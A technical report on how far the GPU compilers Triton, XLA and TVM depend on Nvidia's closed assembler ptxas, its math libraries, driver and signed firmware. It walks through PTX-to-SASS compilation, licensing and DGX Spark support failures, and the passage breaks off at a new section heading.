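# How far Triton, XLA and TVM depend on Nvidia's assembler and libraries

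## The software between a training program and the chip

Triton, XLA and TVM are open-source compilers that turn machine-learning programs into code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most large AI models. A compiler translates code from one form into another, usually from one people can write into one closer to what a machine can run. On Nvidia's GPUs, these compilers normally handle only part of the path from program to chip. Closed Nvidia software handles the rest: an assembler, libraries of ready-made mathematical routines, and much of the driver. The point where this software takes over determines how far the compilers depend on Nvidia.

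### One matrix multiplication, from Python to silicon

The line `c = a @ b` multiplies two matrices in PyTorch, which came out of Meta, and in JAX, which came out of Google. Both are frameworks, or Python libraries for writing and training models. Programmers call the operation a GEMM, for general matrix multiplication. This section uses this line as its example because GEMMs take up the majority of the GPU's cycles in a typical pass through a language model, according to PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor's CuteDSL backend*.

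The framework receives the Python code and passes on a graph, a record of which operations the program performs on which arrays. JAX writes its graph in StableHLO, a portable set of about 100 operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. PyTorch builds a graph when the programmer wraps the code in `torch.compile`. It can also run each line immediately, without a graph, by calling a library routine.

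A graph compiler then turns the graph into a list of kernels to run. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices. JAX uses XLA as its graph compiler, and PyTorch uses TorchInductor by default. Much of the gain at this layer comes from fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel. The *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* from OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, gives the example of a JAX function that multiplies two matrices, scales the result by 0.125 and flips its sign. If the GPU ran these steps as separate kernels, each would write its result to the GPU's main memory for the next to read. XLA merges them into a single kernel that keeps the intermediate results in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units.

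For each operation, the graph compiler can then either generate a new kernel or call a vendor math library, a collection of ready-made kernels from the chip's maker. Nvidia's library for GEMMs is cuBLAS, and its library for convolutions and attention is cuDNN. The programmer may never know which option the compiler chose. JAX, for example, never calls these libraries directly, but XLA calls them for it, according to Nvidia's guide to the JAX software stack. By default, TorchInductor sends a plain matrix multiplication to cuBLAS. With a setting called max-autotune, it also generates its own versions, times all the candidates on the chip and keeps the fastest, a process called autotuning. In *Questions about Inductor code generation for gemm on Nvidia device*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user reported that the best generated version took 13 percent less time than cuBLAS for one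 long, thin matrix of 131,072 rows by 147 columns.

A cuBLAS kernel normally arrives already compiled and goes straight to the driver. A generated kernel must first go through a kernel compiler such as Triton, which turns a description of one kernel into PTX, a low-level code that Nvidia defines. Compilers translate source code into machine code through one or more intermediate representations (IRs), each suited to certain optimisations. *Xe-Forge* (Spoczynski, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) lists the IRs in Triton. The first describes operations on whole blocks of numbers, the next adds how the data is laid out across the GPU's threads, and the last is LLVM IR. The tools for this come from two open-source toolkits, MLIR and LLVM. OpenXLA's *XLA Terminology* explains that MLIR lets compiler writers define their own IRs and convert between them step by step, and that LLVM turns one standard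 low-level IR into code for many kinds of processor.

Triton's and XLA's own code generation stops at PTX, an instruction set for a virtual processor. Nvidia documents PTX but does not publish the encoding of SASS, the machine code its chips run, which differs between generations. Nvidia's closed-source assembler, ptxas, translates PTX into a cubin, a binary file that holds SASS and the data the driver needs to load it. Each cubin runs on only a narrow range of chips. In the numbering that Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* sets out, a cubin for version 8.6 also runs on an 8.9 chip, but not on an 8.0 or a 9.0. PTX works across more generations because the driver contains its own PTX compiler, so a program built in 2018 with PTX inside it can run on a GPU from 2025.

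The driver loads kernels and manages the GPU. It receives the cubin and a request to run it, then copies the code into the GPU's memory and adds a launch command to the GPU's queue. Nvidia's Linux driver consists of a closed-source user-space library, libcuda, which the program calls, and beneath it a set of modules inside the Linux kernel. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and is unrelated to the GPU kernels above.

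Firmware is software that runs on control processors inside the device. Nvidia's GPUs contain several of these processors, which handle secure start-up, initialisation and power management, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. The most relevant here is the GPU System Processor (GSP), whose firmware receives management requests from the driver and prepares the GPU to accept work. This firmware belongs in the list because the GPU cannot run a matrix multiplication without it, although it does not translate or rewrite the multiplication.

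Finally, the chip receives the SASS instructions and the two matrices, does most of the arithmetic in units that Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, and writes `c` to memory.

### Where the three compilers come from

Triton is both a language for writing kernels and the compiler for that language. Tillet, Kung and Cox (2019), in *Triton*, presented the first version at a workshop on machine learning and programming languages. Philippe Tillet then moved to OpenAI, which released version 1.0 in July 2021. The usual alternative was CUDA, Nvidia's own platform, in which the programmer directs individual threads and arranges by hand how data moves into the chip's fast memory. A Triton programmer instead describes operations on blocks of numbers in a language close to ordinary Python. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Triton* (2021), the compiler manages memory and scheduling within each of the GPU's processors,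 while the programmer decides how to divide work between them. In 2021 Triton produced code only for Nvidia GPUs, but it can now also produce code for AMD and Intel chips. Many people run Triton kernels without having written one, because TorchInductor generates them and vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, relies on handwritten ones.

XLA, short for Accelerated Linear Algebra, works on whole programs. Google announced it in March 2017 as a compiler for its TensorFlow framework, which optimised each operation separately and so missed the savings from fusion. XLA made TensorFlow up to 50 percent faster on Nvidia GPUs in Google's internal benchmarks, though Google's *XLA* (2017) also described the compiler as experimental and liable to slow some programs down. XLA was also designed to make TensorFlow easier to run on new kinds of chip. Engineers previously had to rewrite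 every operation for each new kind, whereas XLA breaks complex operations down into a much smaller set of primitives. Google moved the compiler into a shared project in March 2023, and Google's *OpenXLA is available now to accelerate and simplify machine learning* (2023) lists AMD, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Intel, Meta and Nvidia among the co-developers. Nvidia therefore helps to develop an open compiler that calls Nvidia's own closed libraries.

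TVM began in 2017 as a University of Washington research project to deploy trained models on whatever chip the user has. Of the three, it set out most directly to avoid depending on vendor libraries. Chen, Moreau and colleagues (2018) argued in *TVM* that frameworks depended on libraries hand-tuned for a few server GPUs. If a graph optimisation produced a fused operation that the library lacked, the framework had to give up the optimisation or run the new operation slowly. TVM generates many versions of each operation and searches them with a statistical model that learns from timings on the actual chip. In tests on a server GPU, an embedded GPU, an embedded CPU and a custom accelerator, it ran 1.2 to 3.8 times faster than frameworks that used hand-tuned libraries.

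Those results are from 2018 and may not carry over to current GPUs. In the PyTorch forum thread, a participant who defended TorchInductor's much smaller search reported that after days of tuning, TVM was still slower than PyTorch without compilation. This is one person's experience, and they added that results vary with the application. TVM's developers have also redesigned it several times since 2018, and in November 2020 it became a top-level project of the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source software (Apache Software Foundation).

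Triton, XLA and TVM differ in which layers they cover. Triton is only a kernel compiler. XLA is a graph compiler that also generates kernels, some of them by calling Triton. TVM compiles both graphs and kernels itself.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Calling a layer of this software independent of Nvidia can mean that its source is open, so anyone can read, alter and rebuild it. It can also mean that someone other than Nvidia has written a replacement good enough to use, or that the chip will accept a replacement, which depends on the hardware and not on anyone's programming effort. People often confuse these meanings, but a layer can meet one standard and fail another.

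cuBLAS is closed, and yet it has working substitutes. OpenAI reported in 2021 that a Triton programmer could match its speed on 16-bit matrix multiplication in under 25 lines of code, and the forum timings show a generated kernel beating it outright. "Working" needs some care here, since the answer changes with the matrix and the chip. PyTorch's engineers consider Triton good enough for simple element-by-element operations, but they still see GEMMs on the newest hardware as a place where a lot of speed is left to gain. And the Triton kernel that replaces cuBLAS normally goes through ptxas, so a user who drops one closed Nvidia component this way keeps another.

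The driver's operating-system modules are open source, so users can edit and rebuild them, but they are not a substitute for Nvidia's driver. Nvidia publishes the code under the MIT licence and the GPL and installs the open modules by default, and its Blackwell and later GPUs require them. The user-space part of the driver is the same closed software with either the open or the proprietary modules. When Nvidia announced the open modules, it warned that every component of the driver must come from the same release, so modules built from the published source need the user-space part from that release.

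Linux includes Nouveau, an open-source driver that can replace Nvidia's operating-system modules. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* lists memory handling, power control and command submission among its tasks. On recent GPUs, however, Nouveau still depends on GSP firmware that Nvidia extracted from its closed driver, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported.

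Even if Nvidia published the source of the GSP firmware, the chip would not run a modified copy, because the copy would lack a valid signature. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs check the firmware. A security processor starts from read-only memory inside the GPU as soon as the power comes on. The driver sends it the location of a first piece of firmware, along with a hash (a digital fingerprint), a public key and a signature. The security processor verifies the signature before it starts that firmware, which then authenticates and loads the GSP firmware. Because the public key arrives with the signature, the chip must also have some way to recognise Nvidia's key, but the documentation doesn't describe it. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, also authenticates the GSP firmware, through a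 longer chain of checks.

### Why the question matters for AI governance

Some proposals for governing AI would have chips, or software from the chip's maker, check where a chip is or what its owner does with it. One example is the Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering as part of its annual defence bill. It would require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Under the committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as on-site audits. Who can get around the check depends on which layer it is in. Nvidia already has a monitoring program that can estimate a chip's location by communicating with Nvidia's servers, but customers install it themselves, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.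 Owners can usually remove software they installed. A check inside cuBLAS would affect only people who need cuBLAS, while one in firmware that the chip verifies at start-up would be much harder to escape, however many of the layers above it someone had replaced.

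## What Nvidia's assembler does and which compilers call it

ptxas is the first closed Nvidia software to process a kernel that Triton or XLA generates. An ordinary assembler replaces each instruction in a text file with the number that the processor recognises. ptxas also chooses which real instructions to use, which registers hold which values, in what order the instructions run and how long each one waits for the others. A PTX file leaves these choices open, and ptxas has to make them separately for each chip. Nvidia writes that ptxas "behaves more like a compiler than a traditional assembler".

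### Four lines of PTX, step by step

```
ld.global.f32   %f1, [%rd1];
ld.global.f32   %f2, [%rd2];
fma.rn.f32      %f4, %f1, %f2, %f3;
st.global.f32   [%rd3], %f4;
```

These lines load two numbers from the GPU's main memory, multiply them, add the product to a running total in `%f3` and store the result. A simple matrix multiplication mostly repeats these steps, although a fast one would give whole blocks of numbers to the Tensor Cores.

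The fullest public account of what ptxas does with such code is *PTXAS v13.0*, a set of notes by a programmer outside Nvidia who publishes as grigoryevko. The programmer decompiled the version in CUDA 13.0, reconstructing readable code from its machine code, so the names and boundaries of the stages are partly the programmer's interpretation. According to the notes, ptxas is a 37.7-megabyte program that contains no code from LLVM, the open toolkit beneath Triton and XLA, so outsiders can't study any part of ptxas by reading LLVM's source.

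ptxas first parses the text. It checks each instruction against a table of the types that the instruction accepts, and checks that the target chip supports it. It then builds its own intermediate representation, which records which instructions depend on which. In the fragment, the multiply-add needs both loads and the store needs the multiply-add, but the two loads are independent and could run in either order.

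ptxas then optimises the code, in 159 phases by grigoryevko's count. Most would change nothing in a four-line example, but in a real kernel they unroll loops, remove repeated calculations and recompute some values to avoid keeping them in registers. ptxas must also select SASS instructions. According to *Embedded ptxas*, grigoryevko's companion page about Nvidia's linker, the compiler tries every pattern it has for that generation of chip on each instruction and keeps the match with the highest priority. In this example, the loads become `LDG`, the multiply-add becomes `FFMA` and the store becomes `STG`.

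Registers are harder to assign because PTX code can declare any number of them. The example in Nvidia's introduction to PTX declares 23 just to add two vectors. A GPU thread can use at most 255 general-purpose registers and often performs better with far fewer. ptxas works out which values the program still needs at each point and reuses the registers that held the others. For example, once the multiply-add has read `%f1` and `%f2`, the program no longer needs those values, so their registers become free. If a kernel needs too many values at once, ptxas adds instructions that move some of them to memory and back, which programmers call spilling.

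ptxas also has to fix the order of the instructions and the waiting between them. The fragment might end up roughly as follows, with the timing fields in brackets:

```
[B------:R-:W2:-:S01]   LDG.E   R0, [R2.64]
[B------:R-:W3:-:S01]   LDG.E   R1, [R4.64]
[B--23--:R-:W-:-:S04]   FFMA    R6, R0, R1, R6
[B------:R-:W-:-:S01]   STG.E   [R8.64], R6
```

*CuAsmRL* (He and Yoneki, 2025) explains what these fields do. `W2` on the first load sets barrier 2, a flag that stays set until the data arrives. `B--23--` makes the multiply-add wait until barriers 2 and 3 have cleared. `S04` delays the next instruction by four cycles, long enough in this illustration for the multiply-add to finish. The `R` field protects a register that a slow instruction is still reading. The remaining field is a yield flag, which researchers believe is related to load balancing.

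Two mechanisms are needed because arithmetic takes a fixed number of cycles, which a compiler can count, while the time a load takes depends on where in the memory system the data is. Since the Kepler generation, Nvidia's GPUs have left this bookkeeping to the compiler, so a stall count that is too short can produce a wrong answer with no error message. Anyone who wants to replace ptxas would need the right count for every fixed-latency instruction on every chip. He and Yoneki obtained their counts by timing small test programs and by reading counts off code that ptxas had already scheduled. For one integer addition, the second method gave five cycles, one more than the timing test, and an overestimate like that is safe but makes the code slightly slower.

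Finally, ptxas packs each instruction and its timing fields into 128 bits and writes the results to a cubin, along with details such as the kernel's register count. This is the easiest part of grigoryevko's account to check. The notes describe a second encoded copy of each kernel that ptxas stores for debugging and patching, in cubin sections whose names start with `.nv.capmerc`. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) examined a large collection of cubins for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and found such a section beside each of the 30,491 sections of kernel code.

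### Why registers limit the number of threads

A GPU copes with slow memory by keeping many threads ready and switching to others when some have to wait. This only works if the registers of all those threads are on the chip at the same time. An H100 GPU is made up of 132 processors, each with 65,536 registers and room for up to 2,048 threads. To fill a processor with threads, a kernel can therefore use no more than

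65,536 ÷ 2,048 = 32 registers per thread.

Many important kernels use more registers. Nvidia's *Tuning PTXAS for your CUDA kernel* reproduces ptxas's report on an attention kernel for a Hopper chip, the H100's generation. The kernel used 240 registers per thread. At that rate, 65,536 registers are enough for 273 threads, but the hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, so only 8 warps fit. That is 256 threads, an eighth of the maximum. Even with 240 registers per thread, the kernel ran short, and ptxas spilled 52 bytes.

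A kernel can run fewer threads without slowing down, because a thread with many registers can hold a larger piece of the result and start its next loads well before it needs the data. A programmer can cap the number of registers with an option, but Nvidia's *PTX Compiler APIs* describes a good value as a trade-off and gives no rule for finding it. The order of the instructions also matters more with few warps on the processor, since the processor may have no other warp to switch to when one stalls.

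### The same job in several packages

Nvidia ships the translation from PTX to SASS in several forms:

- The ptxas program comes with the CUDA Toolkit, Nvidia's package for developers. Another compiler can write PTX to a file, run ptxas on it and read back the cubin. Nvidia's own C++ compiler, nvcc, runs it automatically.
- nvPTXCompiler is a library that a developer builds into another program. It takes PTX as a string and returns the finished machine code, which the program can store and load later.
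- The linker, nvlink, joins pieces of GPU code that a developer compiled separately, and the nvJitLink library can do such linking while a program runs. By grigoryevko's estimate, about 95 percent of the code in nvlink is a complete copy of the ptxas compiler, which it uses for PTX input and for optimising across the joined pieces.
- The compiler inside the driver translates PTX when a program loads it.

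A project that stops calling ptxas and gives its PTX to the driver no longer has to install or ship an Nvidia compiler. It is hardly more independent, though, because closed Nvidia code still selects the instructions, assigns the registers and sets the timing. This is true whether or not the driver's compiler shares its source with ptxas, which Nvidia's guide to the library leaves open. The project also loses some control, because it gets whichever compiler version came with the user's driver, and an old driver may reject the newest PTX. The driver compiles PTX as it loads it and manages the cache of compiled results itself, and Nvidia presents both as reasons to use the library instead.

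Mojo, a programming language from Modular with its own GPU compiler, has used Nvidia's assembler in three ways, all of which leave the last step of compilation to Nvidia's software. According to Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*, Mojo at first gave PTX to the driver. Kernels then compiled on first use, so a model's first run was unpredictable and users had to warm it up with several runs. Modular fixed this by building a copy of the nvPTXCompiler library into Mojo. When Modular updated the library to CUDA 13, that release's requirements also applied to Mojo, which then needed driver version 580 or later and a chip from the Turing generation or later. Modular then added a setting that lets users with older equipment point Mojo to a ptxas on their own machine. Modular writes that this separates hardware support from what it builds into Mojo, which is true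 only because the user now gets the Nvidia compiler directly.

MLIR supports two of the forms. The LLVM Project's *Target.cpp*, the source file that produces Nvidia binaries, contains one function that runs ptxas and another that calls nvPTXCompiler, if MLIR was built with it. The first function looks for ptxas in a folder that the user can specify, then on the system's search path, then in the usual CUDA location, and returns an error if it finds nothing. No function in the file writes SASS itself. MLIR can pack the PTX next to the finished cubin as a fallback for other chips. It also links in libdevice, Nvidia's library of mathematical functions, before it generates any PTX, so it has a small dependence on Nvidia's code even before it calls the assembler.

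Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, also runs ptxas when it compiles CUDA code. Triton ships with its own copy of ptxas, and XLA can use more than one form of Nvidia's assembler.

### How much ptxas's choices matter

A replacement for ptxas would have to produce fast code as well as correct code, because reasonable translations of the same PTX file can run at different speeds. He and Yoneki measured how much the order of the instructions alone affects speed. They took Triton kernels of the kind that language models use, let Triton's autotuner find the best configuration, and compiled the result with ptxas at its normal optimisation level. They then disassembled the resulting cubin and trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, to rearrange it. At each step the agent moved one memory instruction up or down by one place. The system rebuilt the cubin and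 ran it on the GPU, and the agent earned a reward if the kernel ran faster than before. On Ampere GPUs the rearranged kernels were 9 percent faster on average and 26 percent faster at best.

So the code ptxas produces can be made faster, at least on Nvidia's 2020 generation of chips. The gain is modest next to that from autotuning, where He and Yoneki found that configurations could differ in speed by a factor of two. The result is also weak evidence that anyone could do without ptxas, because the agent started from ptxas's output, kept its instructions and registers, and took much of its information about safe timing from ptxas's schedules.

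Nvidia has since made some of the compiler's internal choices adjustable. From CUDA 13.3, ptxas accepts a file of settings that Nvidia says can change register allocation and scheduling without changes to the kernel's source. In May 2026 Nvidia presented CompileIQ, a tool that searches for good settings for a given kernel, and reported that Meta had gained up to 15 percent on kernels from TritonBench, a set of Triton benchmarks, and from Helion, a kernel language in the PyTorch project. Nvidia's *CompileIQ Documentation* gives a smaller figure for code that is already highly optimised, 2 to 3 percent in some cases. Nvidia warns in the nvcc manual that these files can cause failed compilations or wrong results, and tells users to add correctness checks.

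CompileIQ lets a user tune ptxas without understanding how it works. Nvidia acknowledges that no public compiler option exposes the parameters CompileIQ explores. grigoryevko had counted 1,294 internal settings in the earlier CUDA 13.0 version of ptxas, with names scrambled by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

In 2025, Triton's developers found that 8-bit floating-point work ran about 100 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second) faster when the kernel's name contained the word "cutlass", according to a comment in Triton's code quoted in dsl-learn's *CUDA black magic*. CUTLASS is Nvidia's open-source collection of templates for fast GEMM kernels. Zhu (2025) relays a second report, of a 150 TFLOPS gain, in *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels*.

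Zhu looked for the cause by compiling a test kernel under two names. The PTX was the same apart from the name, but the SASS differed. With "cutlass" in the name, ptxas used different instructions to set registers to zero, and spread the loads from the chip's fast memory among the arithmetic rather than grouping them together. The kernel also used 214 registers per thread, up from 188, which by the calculation above leaves room for 9 warps on a processor instead of 10.

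To measure the effect on speed, Zhu overwrote the word "cutlass" inside ptxas so that no kernel name could match it, then benchmarked more than 15 projects. One CUTLASS example program ran 20 percent slower without the special treatment. The effect was small elsewhere. On an RTX 3090, the treatment made llama.cpp, a program for running language models, a little over 1 percent faster, and Triton's kernels generally did not change. Some kernels ran slower with the treatment.

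These tests leave little doubt that ptxas treats kernels differently because of their names. *Embedded ptxas* also lists a "Cutlass-aware" function among the scheduling functions inside nvlink. The size of the gain that Triton's developers saw is less certain. Zhu tested an RTX 3090 and an H100, whereas dsl-learn's test files are for a Blackwell chip, and dsl-learn compares only the sizes of the cubins. Nvidia presumably limited the more aggressive scheduling to kernels it had tested it on. A Triton developer could therefore write the same PTX as Nvidia's engineers and get slower machine code, and nothing in the PTX would explain why.

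Zhu expects similar surprises from tileiras, a newer Nvidia compiler that is just as closed. It is part of a second compilation path, in which programs describe operations on whole tiles of numbers. Nvidia notes in the nvcc manual that this tile code does not become part of the PTX. An open compiler that used this path would no longer depend on ptxas, but its output would be higher-level than PTX, so Nvidia's software would make more of the compilation decisions.

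### A disassembler but no assembler

Anyone can use Nvidia's disassembler, nvdisasm, to turn a cubin produced by ptxas back into readable SASS. According to Gai, Nvidia provides no public tool for assembling SASS into a cubin for recent data-centre GPUs. Gai also found that nvdisasm prints some different machine words as the same text.

Programmers outside Nvidia have written assemblers for successive generations of its GPUs, first MaxAs and later TuringAs and CuAssembler. Gai's tool learns the encoding from existing cubins. The experiment by He and Yoneki needed a way to reassemble edited code, and their rearranged kernels ran on ordinary GPUs. The driver and the chip evidently accept machine code in a form that ptxas never produced. The obstacles to replacing ptxas are therefore the missing documentation, the work of writing a good optimising compiler, and Nvidia's licence.

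The CUDA licence restricts the study of ptxas. Under the version from Nvidia (2020), users "may not reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" any portion of the development kit. This clause appears to prohibit decompilation notes like grigoryevko's, which could deter a company from building a product on them. Someone who runs nvdisasm on their own kernels faces less legal risk, since Nvidia provides the tool for that purpose. Gai's case is harder to judge, because the tool learned from cubins that include Nvidia's own compiled libraries. Switching to the driver's compiler doesn't avoid the licence, because Nvidia's *End User License Agreement* (2025) covers the display driver as well as the toolkit.

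Separate terms govern redistribution. Nvidia's *End User License Agreement* for CUDA 13.3 has a section on distribution and an attachment for the files that developers may pass on with their own applications. Modular ships the Nvidia library inside Mojo to its users, and Triton's developers ship ptxas to theirs. Both rely on Nvidia's permission, and Nvidia can set different terms for a later release.

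## How Triton compiles a kernel and where Nvidia's tools take over

Triton runs ptxas only at the end of compilation. By then, Triton's open-source code has determined how the kernel divides the matrices, which threads hold which numbers, and which Tensor Core instructions do the arithmetic. The short Triton kernel below computes `c = a @ b` for matrices of 16-bit numbers.

```python
@triton.jit
def matmul(a, b, c, K, BM: tl.constexpr, BN: tl.constexpr, BK: tl.constexpr):
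    row = tl.program_id(0) * BM
    col = tl.program_id(1) * BN
    acc = tl.zeros((BM, BN), dtype=tl.float32)
    for k in range(0, K, BK):
        acc = tl.dot(a.load([row, k]), b.load([k, col]), acc)
    c.store([row, col], acc.to(tl.float16))
```

The arguments `a`, `b` and `c` are descriptors, small records of a matrix's location, its shape and the size of the tile to fetch from it. Many copies of the kernel run at once, and each computes one tile of the result, BM rows by BN columns. At each step along the shared dimension K, each copy loads a tile from each input and adds their product to the running total in `acc`.

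### From Python to PTX

The programmer chooses the tile sizes. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, with BM and BN set to 128 and BK set to 64, the GPU runs 32 × 32 = 1,024 copies of the kernel, and each copy takes 64 steps. The programmer also sets how many warps share a tile and how many steps ahead the kernel fetches input. Programmers usually list several combinations and let Triton's autotuner time them.

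Choices at this level can matter more than anything the compiler does afterwards. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model's attention operation written entirely in Triton. The first version ran at 19.7 percent of state-of-the-art speed and the last at 105.9 percent. The researchers improved it with a better algorithm, autotuning and closer integration with vLLM, and left the rest to the compiler.

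When a program first calls the kernel, Triton reads the syntax tree of the Python function and writes Triton IR. PyTorch's walkthrough describes this form as unoptimised and independent of the machine. But it is already specific to the call, because it contains the data types, the tile sizes and facts such as an address being a multiple of 16, which lets later stages generate code that loads several numbers at once. Triton has to compile the kernel again for a call with a different data type.

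Triton then converts the program to Triton GPU IR, which records which thread holds which number. PyTorch's example adds two vectors in blocks of 1,024 numbers. Triton gives each thread four neighbouring numbers. Four warps of 32 threads cover 512 numbers this way, so Triton repeats the pattern and each thread holds eight. A matrix multiplication needs a layout that suits the Tensor Cores. If four warps share the 128-by-128 tile above on an H100, each of the 128 threads holds 16,384 ÷ 128 = 128 running totals, about half of the 255 registers it can have. With eight warps, each thread holds 64. ptxas assigns the registers later, but the choices Triton and the programmer have already made largely determine how hard that is.

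At this stage Triton also pipelines the loop, starting the loads for later steps while the Tensor Cores work on the current one. Each step of the example needs 32 kilobytes of input, so fetching three steps at a time takes 96 of the roughly 228 kilobytes of fast memory in each of the H100's processors. On newer chips Triton can also assign some warps to load data and others to do arithmetic. Triton's developers extended this feature considerably in version 3.6.

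The next step is LLVM IR, and here Triton settles the important instructions. The multiplication in the example takes these forms on an H100, in simplified notation:

```
Python         acc = tl.dot(a_tile, b_tile, acc)
Triton IR      tt.dot                128x64 * 64x128 -> 128x128
Triton GPU IR  ttng.warp_group_dot   same shapes, plus a layout for 4 warps
LLVM IR        inline assembly containing "wgmma.mma_async..."
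PTX            wgmma.mma_async.sync.aligned.m64n128k16.f32.f16.f16
SASS           HGMMA.64x128x16.F32
```

Each `wgmma` instruction multiplies a 64-by-16 piece by a 16-by-128 piece, so one step of the loop takes eight `wgmma` instructions. Triton writes them into the LLVM IR as inline PTX, which LLVM copies out unchanged. Triton handles many memory operations the same way. LLVM simplifies the surrounding code, such as the address calculations and the loop counter, and its NVPTX backend outputs the whole kernel as PTX.

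All of this code is open, but Nvidia wrote some of it. The release notes for Triton 3.7 credit engineers at Meta, AMD, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel and Google, as well as many individuals. Nvidia and Philippe Tillet planned a joint presentation of the work on Blackwell support at Nvidia's conference in March 2025. Nvidia also contributed the original NVPTX backend to LLVM in 2012. The open part of the pipeline therefore contains a good deal of Nvidia's knowledge about its own chips. Since version 3.7, anyone can add steps to the open stages through plugins, without maintaining a separate copy of Triton. PyTorch presents this as a remedy for forks that quickly fall behind the main project.

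### libdevice, ptxas and the driver

The example kernel only multiplies and adds. A kernel that also computes a hyperbolic tangent or an arc sine can use a routine from Nvidia's libdevice library. Triton links these routines into the kernel while it is still LLVM IR, so LLVM optimises them together with the programmer's code.

libdevice is probably the easiest of the Nvidia parts to replace. Nvidia distributes it in LLVM's own binary format, which standard LLVM tools convert to readable text, and writing accurate mathematical functions is a well-understood job. Triton's AMD backend already uses a corresponding set of files from AMD.

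Triton next writes the PTX to a temporary file and runs the copy of ptxas bundled in its installation folder, with the name of the target chip as an option. An error log in *Tensorrt-llm 1.3.0rc5*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, shows this call. Recent versions of Triton include a second copy, `ptxas-blackwell`, for Blackwell chips. Triton stores the resulting cubin on disk, so ptxas compiles each version of a kernel only once.

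Triton then loads the cubin through libcuda, the closed-source user-space part of the driver. It calls `cuModuleLoadData`, which loads the code and returns a handle, and then makes another driver call to launch the kernel. On Hopper and later chips, a separate driver function converts the descriptors in the example into the form the chip's memory-copying hardware needs. Triton uses libcuda for every launch, but it doesn't need ptxas once the cubin exists.

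How Triton's developers can respond to a fault depends on whether it occurs before or after the PTX file is generated. In Triton 3.7.1, they fixed an error in an LLVM step that simplifies additions, which could make kernels compute wrong results, by adopting a correction to LLVM's source. When they found a ptxas bug that affected Ada chips, they could only change the code that Triton passed to ptxas. They removed this workaround in version 3.7, when it was no longer necessary.

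### The DGX Spark failure

The DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop computer for AI developers, has a Blackwell chip with compute capability 12.1. The ptxas target for code that uses the chip's specific features is `sm_121a`. In *Running Llama-3.1-8B-FP4 get triton error*, an owner reported that Nvidia's own version of a Llama model would not run because `ptxas-blackwell` failed with the error that `sm_121a` "is not defined for option 'gpu-name'". Triton had completed its own stages and written the PTX, but its copy of ptxas came from CUDA 12.8, which did not support the chip.

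The suggested fix was to set four environment variables. One of them, `TRITON_PTXAS_PATH`, pointed Triton to the newer ptxas in the machine's own CUDA installation. The TensorRT-LLM thread shows the effect of this variable more clearly. In April 2026, a user got the same error inside a container that Nvidia publishes. The user had set the variable, but the launching program did not pass it on to the process that compiled the kernels. Once it did, the model ran. This is close to a natural experiment, because only ptxas changed, while the Python code, Triton and LLVM stayed the same.

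Nvidia replied in a thread titled *DGX Spark (SM121) Software Support is Severely Lacking*, where the owner of four of the machines had asked when the chip would get proper support. Nvidia's representative said that Triton is an independent project to which Nvidia contributes, that its developers built it against CUDA 12.8, and that Triton 3.6.0 had addressed the relevant bugs. In the meantime, users could compile Triton themselves or use the copy that comes with PyTorch. The owner objected that 3.6.0 did not exist, since the latest release was 3.5.1. The representative explained that 3.6.0 was a release candidate, available from PyTorch's test downloads and due for release on 21 January 2026 with the next version of PyTorch.

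Version 3.6.0 did appear that month, and Triton's release notes list an upgrade of the Blackwell ptxas to 12.9.86, the version in CUDA 12.9. While working on version 3.7, the developers repeatedly upgraded ptxas and reverted the upgrade before settling on the changes that the Spark and two other new Nvidia products needed. They also added a variable for replacing only the Blackwell copy of ptxas.

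In August 2026 a Spark owner still reported "loads of sm_121a not implemented from ptxas" in a thread called *Abysmal performance and triton crashes*. This is weaker evidence of a continuing fault, because the owner had built the software from source and the log they posted shows a different problem. Their copy of Triton, which is open source, had dropped an old way of addressing memory that vLLM still used. Another user replied that ready-made configurations ran the same model on a Spark about ten times as fast.

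The owner of the four machines also complained that Triton's developers had closed one bug report by treating the chip like one from the older Ampere generation. The owner thought this disabled the features that made it a Blackwell chip. Nvidia answered that the Spark lacks `tcgen05`, the Tensor Core instructions of the data-centre Blackwell chips, and that its matrix arithmetic does resemble Ampere's. This dispute was about which instructions Triton should use, and anyone who disagreed with the developers' choice could edit Triton's source and rebuild it. Users could not change ptxas this way, so they had to get a newer version from Nvidia.

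The same thing had happened with an earlier chip. In *RTX 5070 Ti (Blackwell) + PyTorch Nightly + Triton*, a user with a PyTorch build from May 2025 got the same message for `sm_120`, Nvidia's designation for its consumer Blackwell cards. Mojo has this constraint too. Modular gave new hardware as one reason it updated the Nvidia compiler inside Mojo to CUDA 13.

In these cases Nvidia had already published a suitable ptxas, and the delay came from the time Triton took to adopt it. The cases show that Triton cannot support a new chip before Nvidia's assembler does, but not that Nvidia withheld anything. If Nvidia did withhold ptxas for some chip, Triton's developers could still generate PTX for that chip and pass the PTX to the driver's compiler, as Mojo once did, but that would also require Nvidia's cooperation.

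### A second route through CUDA Tile IR

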